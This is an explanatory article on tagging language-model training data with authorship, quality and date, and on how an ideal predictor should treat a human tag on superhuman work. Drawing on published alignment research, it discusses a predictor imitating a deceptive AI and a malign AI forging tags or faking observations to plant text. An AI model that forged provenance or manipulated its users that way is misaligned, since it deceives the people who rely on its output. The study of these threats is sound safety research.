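# Human-authorship tags paired with quality levels or dates never seen in training

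## What does conditioning on author, quality and date mean?

A language model is a neural network trained to predict text. Its training data are a very large collection of documents, split into tokens (words or pieces of words). During pretraining, the first and longest phase, the network is trained only to estimate which token comes next, given the tokens so far. If a model has had no other training, a user who wants a good essay, or an essay like one by a doctor, can only choose the text that comes before it, which sets the kind of document the model has to continue.

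Developers can make that choice easier by adding a tag, or control code, to each training document that records, for example, its website, its date, its quality score, or whether a human or an AI wrote it. A user who later starts a page with the same tag gets the sort of text that went with it in training. This is fairly easy to understand when the user asks for something the data contained. It is much less clear what a predictor should do, or will do, with a combination that no training document had, such as a human author and work better than any human has produced, or a human author and a future year.

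### Next-token prediction and control codes

Write a document as a sequence of tokens $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$. The chain rule of probability splits the probability of the whole document into one factor per token:

$$p(x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

Here $x_{<i}$ is everything before position $i$. The network computes the factors, and training adjusts its parameters to minimize the total of $-\log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$ over the data. A token that the network gave probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to this total, and one that it gave 0.01 adds 4.6. Truth and quality affect the loss only where they help predict the next token. To generate text, a program samples a token from the network's probabilities, appends it, and repeats.

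Conditioning means adding a piece of information $c$ on which every factor may depend:

$$p(x \mid c) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(x_i \mid x_{<i}, c)$$

*CTRL* (Keskar, McCann and colleagues, 2019) built a model of 1.63 billion parameters around this formula. It joined 140 GB of text into one stream, cut the stream into sequences of 256 or 512 tokens, and put a code for the text's origin at the start of every sequence. A sequence of Amazon reviews therefore began with the Reviews code even if it started mid-review. Other codes, such as a review's star rating, stayed where they naturally occurred in the stream. For ordinary web pages, the code was the page's address. The code is another token, and the network learns to use it because it helps predict the tokens that follow.

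The codes visibly changed the output. Given the opening words "A knife", the model wrote a stabbing scene under the Horror code and a satisfied customer's comment under Reviews. A rating of 5.0 produced praise for a hair product, and 1.0 produced a complaint about a flimsy case. These ratings grade the product, whereas a quality condition here specifies the quality or expertise of the writing itself. Dates in web addresses also affected the text. Keskar and colleagues invented a CNN address about a US president meeting a British prime minister and changed only the year. The model wrote about Bush and Blair for 2007, Obama and Cameron for 2014, and Trump and May for 2018. Blair had left office before the September 2007 date in the address, and Trump and May had first met well before September 2018. The date condition moved the text to roughly the right period, and the training had given the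 model no reason to be more precise.

### Why anyone wants author, source and date tags

In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) argue that people who use a language model should care whether it is imitating a person or a machine, even if the answer is good. A predictor returns the likely continuation of a document. If the document's most likely author is an AI system, the output is a guess at what that system would write, and if that system is deceptive, the guess may be deceptive too. This matters even if the predictor isn't very capable. Hubinger and colleagues compare it to a human doing their best to imitate a malign superintelligence, and nobody should take that person's advice either. They consider text by humans, even unusual humans, fairly safe, so they propose asking a predictor for the most useful possible *human* work. Their standard example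 is research on AI safety.

Typing "New York Times" at the top of a page is an unreliable way to specify the source, because the writer of a parody can do the same. Hubinger and colleagues therefore suggest training on documents that carry their true web address and date inside a special marker, with the two items in random order and at random points in the text. At the start of a document, the marker works like a control code. Later in the text, it lets a developer interrupt the document and see which source and date the network predicts. Hubinger and colleagues also want developers to commit, publicly and obviously, to never putting a false label into the training data. They think false labels at the time of use should do no harm, provided that the network has learned to predict its training data and not any stream of text that looks similar.

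Their marker gives the source and date but not the author, who has to be inferred. *A "Bitter Lesson" Approach to Aligning AGI and ASI*, a blog post, proposes explicit authorship tags in a synthetic training set, where paired tags enclose everything that an AI in the text does, thinks or says. Its purpose is the opposite, to keep the finished model inside the AI tags, where all the examples behave well. An earlier post by the same author, *How to Control an LLM's Behavior (why my P(DOOM) went down)*, adds quality conditions, with tags for the writer's estimated IQ and education and for whether a text was heavily edited.

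Engineers in machine translation had been tagging machine-made text for years before that. In back-translation, a reverse model translates human sentences from the target language into the source language, which yields extra sentence pairs with one real and one synthetic sentence. *Multi-Domain Adaptation in Neural Machine Translation Through Multidimensional Tagging* (2021) describes marking such pairs with a token that identifies them as machine-generated. Meta's translation project also used this tag, and *No Language Left Behind* (2022) explains that it helps the model tell noisy data from natural data, so that it does not overfit to the noise. The tag applies to only half of each pair, since a human wrote the sentence that the model learns to produce, but it is an authorship tag in daily use, and it improved results.

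Experiments with web addresses hint at what a tag comes to mean to a network. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) tested putting the source address before each document for the first 90% of training and leaving it off for the rest. This sped up learning. The paper concluded, partly from runs with the addresses scrambled into meaningless strings, that the address helped mainly by grouping together documents from the same source. So a tag need not mean anything in English. "Human" would stand for whatever the documents that carry it have in common, including that none is better than a human can manage.

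Quality tags seem to teach a model less than URLs do. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) compared three kinds of label and found that with URLs, a model trained on 60 billion tokens matched one given standard training on 100 billion, while quality scores made no noticeable difference. Perhaps a model can infer quality from a few lines of a document, so a quality label adds little. Authorship is more like a URL. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) defines metadata as information that a reader cannot directly observe in the document, and authorship fits that definition.

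### A tag is an observation

A tag can be wrong about the text it describes. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with an example from earlier work, in which a model predicts the images from a camera watching a diamond in a vault. A thief could steal the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the lens without changing the images, so a user who asks for futures in which the camera shows a diamond gets some in which the diamond is gone. For a language model, the "camera" is the whole process by which text gets written, published, collected and filtered into training data. Users can condition only on what that process records. Hubinger and colleagues call this an observation conditional, and they note that even genuine-looking metadata can be faked or mislabelled.

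Conditioning on the human tag therefore means predicting "a document that the collectors tagged *human*". The difference between this and "a document by a human" depends on the label error rate, the share of documents tagged human that an AI wrote. If that share is 2%, an ideal predictor that sees only the tag should write as an AI 2% of the time. These errors may not be spread evenly across good and bad documents, so the next section uses Bayes' rule to work out what an ideal predictor should infer from a human tag on superhuman work.

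Better records lower the error rate but don't eliminate errors. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) discusses cryptographically signed provenance records, which accompany a text and give evidence of how it was produced. A valid signature shows that the record is intact, but not that the history it records is true or complete.

The "human" tag is also ambiguous. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) separates a document's ideas from its prose, and either can come from a person or a model, which gives four cases. One of the study's datasets consists of stories that people wrote in their own words from a model's ideas. A collector who looks at prose would tag these stories as human. For Hubinger and colleagues' purpose, this is the worst case to get wrong because, as they point out, a malign AI could persuade people to write what it wants, and any filter for AI prose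 would let the result through.

All this is a way to think about a model's behaviour, not a description of the network's insides. In a comment on the forum version of their paper, one of Hubinger and colleagues says this about the picture of a model reasoning backwards from observations to hidden causes, and does not expect the network literally to reason that way. Researchers have to measure whether a given model behaves *as if* it did.

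### Combinations that the data do not contain

Take a made-up corpus of chess games in which every game carries an authorship tag and a measure of how strong the play is.

| | Club level | World-champion level | Stronger than any human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tagged human | many games | some games | none |
| Tagged AI | some games | some games | many games |

The training support is the set of combinations that occur in the training data, here five cells of the six. For a cell with author $a$ and quality $q$, the conditional probability is

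$$p(x \mid a, q) = \frac{p(x, a, q)}{p(a, q)}$$

Estimating probabilities from corpus counts gives zero divided by zero for the empty cell, and the loss has no term for it either. The network will still return probabilities there, as it does for any input, but they depend on what it learned from the other five cells. It may have learned that the author tag sets the style of play and the quality tag sets its strength, in which case the network would produce very strong games in a human style for the sixth cell. It may instead have learned that human games stop at champion level. The data in the five filled cells fit both patterns.

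One kind of empty cell is an *unseen combination*, whose values each occur in training but never together. Suppose a collector has expert essays from every year except 2013, and plenty of ordinary text from 2013. Experts did write that year, so a request for an expert essay from 2013 has a right answer, and the collector merely missed the examples. Keskar and colleagues tried a few combinations of this kind, including a political forum's control code with an opening in French.

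An *out-of-range value* is a single value beyond any in training. For example, *How to Control an LLM's Behavior* suggests a tag for an IQ band of 145 to 160, then discusses asking for 175 to 180, "if the model can extrapolate numbers well". The result depends heavily on how the developers write the number. If every band has its own token, the token for an absent band was never trained, so its effect is arbitrary. If they spell the band out in digits, the model might continue the trend. The later post on the "Bitter Lesson" argues against expecting much extrapolation, because a base model learns to predict people with IQs of 50 to 150 and, whatever its computing power, has never seen text from anyone with an IQ of 1,000.

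The last reason is that the combination rarely or never occurs in the world. Hubinger and colleagues ask what a predictor should make of an exceptionally strong chess game. In 1990 the most likely explanation was a pair of exceptional human players, but by 2022 a sufficiently strong game almost certainly came from a machine. More thorough data collection would not turn up human games of that strength, because there are none to collect, and a predictor with some knowledge of chess has good reason to expect the cell to be empty. If the condition also specifies the date 1990, no player of that time, human or machine, could have produced a game of 2022 engine strength.

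The combination of human authorship and superhuman quality belongs in this group by definition, if superhuman quality means quality that no human could have reached without AI help and the tag means that no AI helped. Any document in that cell therefore has the wrong tag. Such documents exist in chess, where some players have secretly consulted an engine, so the sixth cell may hold a handful of games in a large real corpus.

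### Four possible outcomes

A predictor given the human tag and a request for superhuman work can produce one of four results. The tag may hold, so the text is as good as requested and still reads as a human's. There may be an override, where the output follows the quality condition, or the text so far, and contradicts the tag. The quality may fall back to what humans produce. Or the text may break down into repetition or nonsense.

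Hubinger and colleagues provide samples that resemble three of these outcomes. None of their prompts contained an authorship tag, the models date from 2022 or earlier, and each sample was a first attempt, so the samples illustrate the outcomes but are not evidence of how often they occur.

Quality dropped back when GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, was given the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem" (alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend). The model wrote that no single solution exists and continued with generalities, as a real article under that title probably would. With "ARC Technical Report" added to the title (ARC is an alignment research group), the text announced a full solution but contained little else. Anyone who scores outputs for quality has to guard against this, because a request for better work can produce text that only claims to be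 better.

Something close to an override happened when another version of GPT-3.5 ended an article on the future of AI with a line crediting "an AI writer". When Hubinger and colleagues moved the credit line to the top of the page, the model filled in the name Sophia. By the end of the article, the text had apparently become evidence about its own author. The closing line would have contradicted a human tag at the top. However, OpenAI had fine-tuned this model to follow instructions, which may have made it more likely to call itself an AI.

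Davinci, a model with no fine-tuning, tended to repeat itself or recite memorised passages when it always output the likeliest next token. Keskar and colleagues report that this method causes repetition even in large, well-trained models. Broken text after a strange combination of tags is therefore weak evidence that the combination is at fault, unless the same decoding settings produce sound text for a combination that occurs in the training data.

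The hardest outcome to recognise is the one where the tag holds and the model predicts a human author. If a brilliant proof follows the human tag, the network may have predicted a brilliant human or an AI whose work had been mislabelled as human, and the proof could be word for word the same in either case. Hubinger and colleagues expect careful conditioning to work, at best, up to the level that some conceivable person or group of people could reach. They argue that asking for more practically guarantees that the model predicts an AI. Their argument is about what a good predictor would do, and they don't measure where that limit lies for any actual model.

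## What should an ideal predictor infer from a human tag on superhuman work?

An ideal predictor's probabilities are as accurate as its training data allow. It has to treat the human tag and the quality condition as two observations about one document and estimate which documents would carry both. If the requested quality is ordinary, humans wrote nearly all of those documents. If it is at or beyond the limit of what people can do, the combination needs an explanation, and the possible explanations lead to very different text.

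| Explanation | Is the human tag right? | What the predictor would then write |
|---|---|---|
| An exceptional human | Yes | Work as good as requested |
| A large group of humans | Yes | Work as good as requested, perhaps the product of years |
| A human who used AI | Depends on the collector's rule | A mixture, such as human prose around a machine's ideas |
| An AI document that got the wrong tag by accident | No | Whatever AI systems write at that level |
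| An AI document with a forged tag | No | Whatever the forger wants people to read |
| Fiction or parody | Yes | A story about a brilliant result, without the result |
| An ordinary human document with a wrong quality score | Yes | Ordinary work |
| A prompt that someone typed to query a model | The tags describe no real document | Possibly just more of the prompt |

Allowing for a large group raises the limit on what humans could produce. Hubinger and colleagues put the top of the human range at what a group of highly capable people could do under perfect conditions in some reasonable time, say five years. That is far more than one author could do, so a predictor that considered only lone authors would reject the human tag at too low a level of quality.

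Fiction is also a plausible explanation, because the same words can appear in a joke or a serious document. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of the title "The Definitive Alignment Textbook (with endorsements)", which would suit an April Fools' post as well as a textbook. They would address this ambiguity by adding observations, such as the post still being online on other days, news coverage from reliable outlets, and signed statements from researchers. They don't expect the problem to be severe.

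The predictor may also infer that the text is a prompt, since web text now contains many examples of people querying language models. If a condition is improbable enough, "someone is trying to get something out of a model" becomes a better explanation than "this really happened", and the predictor may continue with whatever that person would have typed next. It could interpret a human tag next to a superhuman score this way, since hardly anyone has a reason to write that pair except to make a request. Hubinger and colleagues think true metadata in training helps but doesn't guarantee that the predictor will avoid this inference, because people can put invented metadata into prompts too. They expect developers to solve the problem anyway, because a model that only extends prompts is useless.

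Evidence that a document's author wasn't just a lucky human can also make an AI author more likely. *Conditioning Generative Models*, a blog post that preceded the paper by Hubinger and colleagues, imagines a prompt that introduces Alice, "the world's best alignment researcher", who then does well on a set of research tasks. Alice may be a capable and helpful researcher, a deceptive AI that is playing along, or an overconfident human who got lucky. To exclude the lucky human, the post adds 132 theorems with Alice's proofs. Known theorems can't show that she is much better than the best humans, so the next version credits her with solutions to 47 open problems, which three proof-checking programs and seven respected researchers have confirmed. This rules out luck, but it also rules out most human authors, and the post concedes that Alice could have taken over the world and manipulated the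 checkers. Similarly, the higher a user sets a quality condition, the fewer humans could have written the document.

### Working the odds

Suppose a corpus has a billion documents tagged human, and 0.1% of those tags are wrong, so AIs wrote a million of the documents. Suppose also that 1 in 10 million human-written documents and 1 in 1,000 AI-written documents have the requested quality. The 999 million human documents then include about 100 of that quality, and the million AI documents include about 1,000. A document with both tags is therefore about 10 times as likely to be by an AI as by a human. An ideal predictor that sees only the two tags should write as an AI about 91% of the time, even though 99.9% of the human tags are correct.

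Bayes' rule gives the same result in general form. Let $\varepsilon$ be the label error rate and $q$ the requested quality:

$$\frac{P(\text{AI} \mid \text{human tag}, q)}{P(\text{human} \mid \text{human tag}, q)} = \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon} \times \frac{P(q \mid \text{AI})}{P(q \mid \text{human})}$$

The fraction with $\varepsilon$ is the odds that the tag is wrong before considering quality, here 1 to 999. The fraction on the right is how many times more often AIs reach that quality than humans do, here 10,000.

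For the human explanation to have a 99% probability, the odds of mislabelling to human authorship must be 1 to 99. This requires $\varepsilon/(1-\varepsilon)$ to be 1 in 990,000, an error rate of about one in a million. The corpus would then have 1,000 mislabelled documents, and it would have one mislabelled document of the requested quality for 100 of that quality by humans.

An error rate of one in a million is very hard to verify. A collector who checks 10,000 randomly chosen human tags and finds no mistake still can't tell whether the rate is that low, since an error rate of 1 in 10,000 would produce a clean sample 37% of the time. It takes about three million checks without a mistake to be 95% confident the rate is below one in a million.

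For ordinary quality, suppose 20% of human documents and 40% of AI documents reach the requested level. The right-hand fraction is then only 2, and with an error rate of 0.1% the odds are about 500 to 1 that a human wrote the document. The table gives the probability of human authorship at each quality level.

| Label error rate | Ordinary quality (20% of human, 40% of AI documents) | Rare quality (1 in 10 million human, 1 in 1,000 AI documents) |
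|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 98% | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99.8% | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.98% | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | over 99.99% | 99% |

So a tag that is wrong once in a hundred documents is perfectly good for ordinary requests and nearly worthless for the rare ones.

The calculation assumes that mislabelled AI documents are typical of AI documents, which may well be false. If the collector uses software that catches clumsy machine text, the AI documents that slip through will be better than average. If 1 in 100 of them reaches the requested quality, the odds for an AI author rise from 10 to 1 to 100 to 1. If the collector instead inspects the best documents with special care and removes nine out of ten false tags among them, the odds fall from 10 to 1 to even. The odds depend on the error rate at the requested quality, which can be very different from the average over the whole corpus.

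The quality score can be wrong too. Suppose the scoring method mistakenly gives a top score to one in a million ordinary human documents. The corpus then has about 1,000 ordinary documents with both the human tag and the top score, alongside the 1,000 by AIs and the 100 by exceptional humans. Given that tag and score, an ideal predictor should produce ordinary human work 48% of the time, AI work 48% of the time, and exceptional human work about 5% of the time. A mediocre response to a request for brilliant work may therefore be the correct prediction from the data, even though people tend to call it a failure.

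If superhuman work means work that no human could produce, and labeling errors ever occur, however rarely, an ideal predictor should conclude that a human tag on such work is false. The author could be human only if the work isn't as good as its score. But the data don't directly show the limit of human ability, so a real predictor has to estimate it. If the estimate is uncertain, the predictor should give some probability to a human exceeding everything on record.

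Even if the predictor gives the human explanation a 99% probability, a user who draws 100 independent samples has a 63% chance of getting at least one that the predictor wrote as an AI. Hubinger and colleagues make the same point about deceptive AIs. If each run has a probability $p$ of predicting one, a user can expect to meet one after roughly $1/p$ runs. They add that the runs may not be independent from the user's point of view, because the predictor might be nearly certain that such AIs exist, or nearly certain that they don't, without the user knowing which. In that case more samples add little risk, since either nearly all of them are bad or hardly any are.

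### Chess in 1990 and 2022

These odds change as machines improve. In the chess example, the most likely author of a very strong game changed from a human to a machine between 1990 and 2022. Hubinger and colleagues give two reasons to expect the same shift in text, and each corresponds to one part of the formula. As AIs write more of the web, more AI documents enter the corpus, which raises $\varepsilon$ unless labelling improves to match. As AIs get better, a larger share of their documents reaches any given quality, which raises the fraction on the right.

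The second effect can be large even if the labelling stays equally good. Suppose that after a few years 1 in 10 AI documents reaches the rare quality, up from 1 in 1,000, while the human rate stays the same. With a label error rate of 0.1%, the odds for an AI author rise from 10 to 1 to 1,000 to 1. To bring the probability of a human author back to 99%, the collector would need an error rate of about 1 in 100 million. A corpus's tags may therefore be accurate enough for a request one year but not for the same request a few years later.

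An early date can nearly rule out a strong engine, which the human tag can't do. If the predictor believes that a game is from 1990, this holds whatever the label error rate. But if the request combines that date with 2022 engine strength, only odd explanations remain. Hubinger and colleagues discuss the same difficulty for a predictor that has seen later data and is given a condthat contradicts them, such as a nuclear war in 2020. The predictor might conclude that the user wants an alternative history, that the document is fiction, or that a deceptive superintelligence tampered with the past. The same problem comes up in the discussion under *Conditioning Generative Models with Restrictions*, about how to place future research in the past without making a malicious AI the most likely explanation.

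### A floor under improbable conditions

Hubinger and colleagues worry less about accidental false tags than about an AI that deliberately misleads people. The obvious defence is to add conditions that make powerful AI unlikely. Their examples are a disaster that destroys chip factories, a supply chain collapse, a solar flare, and a nuclear war that enough safety researchers survive to continue their work. These events don't have to be desirable, because the user only wants to read the research that people in such a world would write.

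They object to their own defence that a condition about later events can't push the probability of an AI author below the probability the predictor gives to a malign superintelligent AI already existing. If such an AI can fake any observation, it can fake the news reports about the ruined factories as well. The condition is also improbable in itself, which counts against the innocent explanation that the reports are real.

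*Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* (Lucassen and colleagues, 2022) puts this as an update on odds. Let $m$ be the predictor's prior probability that a manipulative AI exists, and $c$ the probability that the condition would come about naturally, without one. If the AI can always make the condition come true, the odds after conditioning are

$$\frac{m}{1-m} \times \frac{1}{c}$$

If $m$ is 1 in 10,000 and the condition's natural probability $c$ is 1 in 100, the odds of manipulation are 1 to 100. The odds are even when $c$ is 1 in 10,000, and 1,000 to 1 in favour of manipulation when $c$ is 1 in 10 million. The floor for $c$ is therefore roughly $m$, and below it the user should expect to be reading the malign AI's work.

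The $m$ and $c$ in this formula are the predictor's probabilities, not the user's. If the predictor has learned enough about international politics to consider a nuclear war far less likely than the user does, the user can go below the floor without noticing. Hubinger and colleagues suspect that $m$ could be quite high by the time anyone has a predictor this good, if only because the predictor won't know what other AI laboratories have built.

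How much of this risk a user should accept depends on the alternatives. Lucassen and colleagues advise never using a condition less probable than the odds of a manipulative AI multiplied by the odds of success by some other route. If the odds of manipulation are 1 to 10,000 and an alternative plan has a 20% chance of success (odds of 1 to 4), the cut-off is 1 in 40,000. The cut-off drops as the alternatives get worse, because a bigger gamble is reasonable for someone with no other hope, so staying above it does not guarantee safety.

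### Can an AI really fake any observation?

The argument depends heavily on the 1 in that formula, which stands for an AI that wants to satisfy the user's condition, knows what the condition will be, and can bring it about. If any of these is doubtful, the number is smaller, which lowers the floor.

The oddest part is why an AI that had taken over the world would stage a thousand years of fake safety research. Lucassen and colleagues suggest that it might expect people in other possible worlds to run predictors and use the output, so planting text would let it gain influence there with little effort. In the discussion under *Conditioning Generative Models*, one commenter similarly fears that a hidden AI might put the world through strange motions to get itself simulated. The post's author asks why this is more likely than humans doing something strange, and argues that the predictor's prior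 comes from an enormous amount of data about the actual world, which should favour things that happen in it. Nobody settles the point there, and it is hard to see how anyone could without measuring what a given model expects.

A commenter on the post by Lucassen and colleagues analyzed foreknowledge more precisely. If the AI has to guess the condition and succeeds with probability $p$, the update is $p/c$ rather than $1/c$, and it can even count against manipulation. To keep $p$ small, the commenter proposes that users write many equally good conditions and pick one at random.

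The reply gives an example with four helpful events, of which at most one can happen, each with a natural probability of 1/8. If the user picks one at random, the AI guesses right 1/4 of the time, so the update towards manipulation is 1/4 divided by 1/8, a factor of 2. If the user instead conditions on "one of the four happens", the natural probability is 1/2 and the AI can satisfy the condition for certain, so the update is again a factor of 2. Randomising therefore has no advantage over conditioning on a less specific event. The commenter accepts this, although the person who replied wants a rigorous proof before giving up on the idea.

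A malign AI seeking readers could easily foresee that people will ask predictors for excellent human work, so it would tag its documents as human-written.

The malign AI's ability to bring the condition about is more doubtful here than in the factory example. A report that chip factories are in ruins concerns the whole world, so faking it once could be enough. A pair of tags describes one document among a billion, so the inference depends on the share of documents with those tags that the malign AI wrote. If it slipped in 100 such documents and another 1,000 were ordinary AI text mislabelled as human, the predictor would mostly write like an ordinary AI. The malign AI would dominate only if the requested quality were beyond ordinary AIs as well as humans. A request for a complete solution to the alignment problem may be such a case, and it is the one Hubinger and colleagues have most in mind.

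They admit that the assumption of perfect faking is "clearly not fully true" and say that any shortfall works in the user's favour. If the AI would meet the condition only 1 time in 1,000, the floor falls by a factor of 1,000. The argument still gives a floor, but its value could be almost anything.

### A world where human research is further along

Hubinger and colleagues also offer a defense of the human explanation. Given astonishingly good research dated today, the predictor might infer that the user is asking about a counterfactual world in which the field is more advanced. It would then write what human researchers in that world would write.

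In the formula, $c$ has to include every innocent way the document could exist. Suppose the chance of the document existing innocently is 1 in a trillion, given the state of research as the predictor knows it. Suppose the predictor also assigns a 1 in a million chance to human research being decades ahead of the public record, and that in such a world the document would exist 1 time in 10. Then $c$ is at least 1 in 10 million, 100,000 times higher than the direct estimate. As long as advanced human researchers could have written the requested document, $c$ can't fall much below this, however remarkable the document is. Hubinger and colleagues describe this effect as a floor on the improbability and hence a ceiling on how weird the predictions get.

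Whether that is enough depends on $m$. If $m$ is 1 in 10,000 and the AI can fake anything, manipulation is still 1,000 times as likely as advanced humans. If $m$ is 1 in a billion, advanced humans are 100 times as likely as manipulation. The disagreement depends on two tiny probabilities inside a model, and neither has an obvious value.

The predictor might assign a low probability to a world with more advanced human research. If it was trained on millions of recent papers, each one is evidence of roughly how far human research has got, and against a field being secretly decades ahead. Hubinger and colleagues consider removing this contradictory information from the training data, but the model might then learn to predict the filter. Human progress also can't explain work that no human society could produce.

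### Override by inference and override by shortcut

These calculations describe what a predictor *should* do with the tags. If an ideal predictor writes as an AI despite the human tag, it does so because an AI probably wrote the document. A neural network can do the same for a more mundane reason.

Suppose every training document with the top quality score also carries the AI tag, and AI documents have a recognisable style. The top score alone is then enough to predict that style, so the network doesn't have to learn whether the style depends on the score or the author. When a user pairs the top score with the human tag, the network may follow the score and write in the AI style. This could happen even if every tag in the corpus were correct, because it doesn't depend on the network estimating how often tags are wrong.

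*The Case for Predictive Models*, a blog post from about a year after the paper by Hubinger and colleagues, grants that pretrained models may be something like a collection of heuristics that react without a deeper understanding of the world, and that they would then generalise poorly. Its author expects causal understanding to emerge if models keep improving to the point of being dangerous, but this is a forecast about future models and doesn't help us interpret a current one. Hubinger and colleagues found GPT-3.5 insensitive to some plain clues. When asked whether newspaper articles were authentic, it accepted one about snow in New York that was dated July.

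A single output can't show which kind of override produced it, but the rates can. With the made-up numbers above, an ideal predictor should write as an AI in 91% of samples at the rare quality and 0.2% at the ordinary one. If developers retrain it on a corpus with one labelling error in a million, the 91% should fall to about 1%. A shortcut need not follow these rates. It could easily persist after retraining on the cleaner labels, and it could appear in ordinary requests, where the model should follow the tag. A model that wrote as an AI in 20% of ordinary essays tagged human would do so at 100 times the expected rate, which a mislabelling rate of 0.1% couldn't explain.

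A network can also depart from the ideal by following the human tag more closely than an ideal predictor would. If it learned the authorship and quality tags separately, it would produce superb work in a human style every time, even though an AI would more likely have written the document. It would do so because it doesn't infer who the author must be. That may be the better outcome for someone worried that the network will predict a malign AI.

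A model that overrides the human tag even after training on clean labels hasn't necessarily learned a shortcut. A sensible predictor that has seen a million human documents with no sign of a false tag still can't put the error rate at zero. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate the chance of something that hasn't happened yet, gives about one in a million. If AIs reach the requested quality 100 million times as often as humans, an AI author is then about 100 times as likely as a human one. An experimenter who wants to detect a shortcut should therefore test moderate quality levels, where a human author is more likely even under a pessimistic estimate of the label error rate.

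## Do control codes combine in pairings never seen in training?

A developer can test whether a network has learned a shortcut by leaving a combination out of the training data and then asking for it. Researchers have done this with controllable text generators since at least 2017, mostly with pairs such as a sentiment and a topic. Correct behaviour on unseen combinations of known parts is called compositional generalization.

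Keskar and colleagues gave two informal examples with CTRL. They first combined the code for a dieting forum with the format for translations, an English sentence followed by its German version. The model wrote about losing ten kilos, alternating between English and German and staying on the subject from line to line. It couldn't have learned to stay on the subject from the translation data, which consisted of shuffled single lines, but the forum posts ran over several connected lines, so both codes affected the output. In the second example, they put the code for a politics forum before a title in French, a pairing they did not find in the training data. The model continued in French as an American unhappy with US immigration policy. It also added an invented forum link that calls the United States very left-wing, although the title calls it right-wing.

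These are two hand-picked samples without a score. The French example is also easier than it looks, because its opening words were in French and a language model tends to continue in the same language.

### Multiplying two conditions

A short derivation shows when two codes ought to combine. Let $a$ and $b$ be two labels and $x$ a text. Bayes' rule gives

$$p(x \mid a, b) = \frac{p(x)\, p(a, b \mid x)}{p(a, b)}$$

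Now assume that the labels are independent given the text, so that someone who has the text and one label learns nothing more about the other label. Then $p(a, b \mid x) = p(a \mid x)\, p(b \mid x)$. Bayes' rule also turns $p(a \mid x)$ into $p(x \mid a)\, p(a) / p(x)$, and likewise for $b$. After substituting both and dropping everything that doesn't depend on $x$, the result is

$$p(x \mid a, b) \propto \frac{p(x \mid a)\, p(x \mid b)}{p(x)}$$

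No term on the right side of the equation requires a document with both labels, so a developer could train a separate model on each label and compute the unseen combination from the two.

The assumption is reasonable if software computes the quality score from the text alone, because the authorship tag then can't affect the score. It fails if, for example, the collector checks the authorship of high-scoring documents more carefully, because a human tag on a given text is then more trustworthy when the score is high.

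FUDGE, a method from 2021, applies the same idea one token at a time. A classifier reads the text so far plus a candidate next token and estimates the probability that the finished text will have the requested attribute. FUDGE multiplies the language model's probability for the token by that estimate. For several attributes, it multiplies by one estimate for each, which assumes the attributes are independent given the text so far. That assumption is stronger for a partial text than for a complete one. After a neutral first sentence, a human author and a superhuman result may each still be plausible, so the product is fairly high even if no document has both.

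The product rule also gives an answer for human authorship paired with superhuman quality, but that answer depends on numbers that training barely constrains. The right-hand side of the formula is proportional to $p(x)\, p(a \mid x)\, p(b \mid x)$, so we can calculate it for a made-up corpus in which nearly all the remaining documents are ordinary machine text and contribute almost nothing.

| Kind of text | Share of corpus | Chance of a human tag | Chance of the top score | Product |
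|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, human style | 90% | 0.99 | 1 in a million | 8.9 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Superb, machine style | 0.01% | 0.001 | 0.9 | 9.0 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Superb, human style | 1 in a billion | 0.9 | 0.9 | 8.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

A generator that follows the rule would write ordinary human text 91% of the time, superb machine text 9% of the time, and the superb human text the user asked for less than 0.1% of the time. Now suppose the network underestimates how often an ordinary human essay gets the top score by mistake, and puts it at 1 in 100 million. The shares become 9% ordinary human text, 90% superb machine text and 0.8% superb human text. If the network were predicting scores from documents, this error would add about 0.000004 per document to its loss, far less than a single hard-to-predict token adds. Training therefore puts almost no pressure on the network to correct the error, even though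 it determines whether the output is usually ordinary human text or machine text.

The factors can also have the same gap as the data. Suppose a corpus of product reviews has no negative reviews of tablets. A model of $p(x \mid \text{tablet})$ learns that people like tablets, and a model of $p(x \mid \text{negative})$ learns that complaints are about other things. Both give a negative tablet review almost no probability, so multiplying them doesn't help. Similarly, if AIs wrote all the documents with the top score, a model of $p(x \mid \text{top score})$ is a model of machine writing.

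### Leaving one combination out

Ficler and Goldberg (2017), in *Controlling Linguistic Style Aspects in Neural Language Generation*, trained a recurrent network, an older design than CTRL's, on 2.8 million sentences from film reviews, each with six labels. They then removed all 75,421 sentences that were both about the plot and in a personal voice, and retrained the model. The remaining data still included 336,567 sentences about plots and 477,738 in a personal voice. When they asked for both together, every generated sentence had a personal pronoun and 82.4% were about the plot, compared with 97.8% for a model trained on all the data. They assigned both labels with simple rules, such as counting a sentence as personal if it contained "I" or "my".

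The two labels are almost unrelated in these reviews. If they were independent, about 82,000 sentences would have both, close to the actual 75,421. The product rule should work well for such a pair.

The study's "professional" label comes closer to an authorship tag. It marked sentences by professional critics or by users whom the review site had named "super-reviewers" for writing good reviews, so it mixes who wrote the text with how good it is. Ficler and Goldberg showed crowd workers 1,000 pairs of generated sentences, and a majority picked out the professional one in 72.1% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. This label was evidently harder to recognise in the output than a pronoun. Ficler and Goldberg never held out a combination that included it.

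*PCFG-based Natural Language Interface Improves Generalization for Controlled Text Generation* (Zhang, Glass and He, 2022) compares two systems, both based on GPT-2 small, that take commands in English, such as a request for a news report on sport. The prefix model takes the command as the start of the document and continues from there. The FUDGE variant uses a classifier to check whether the text so far fits the whole command.

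For the held-out test, they picked one topic and left the length out of every training command for it, while commands for the other topics still specified a length. Then they asked for that topic at a given length, and repeated this with each topic in turn. They did the same for restaurant and business reviews, with sentiment in place of topic. An output counted as correct only if both attributes were right.

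| | News, all pairs in training | News, pair left out | Reviews, all pairs in training | Reviews, pair left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix model | 61.2% | 59.3% | 54.7% | 53.7% |
| FUDGE variant | 91.4% | 54.8% | 64.0% | 4.6% |

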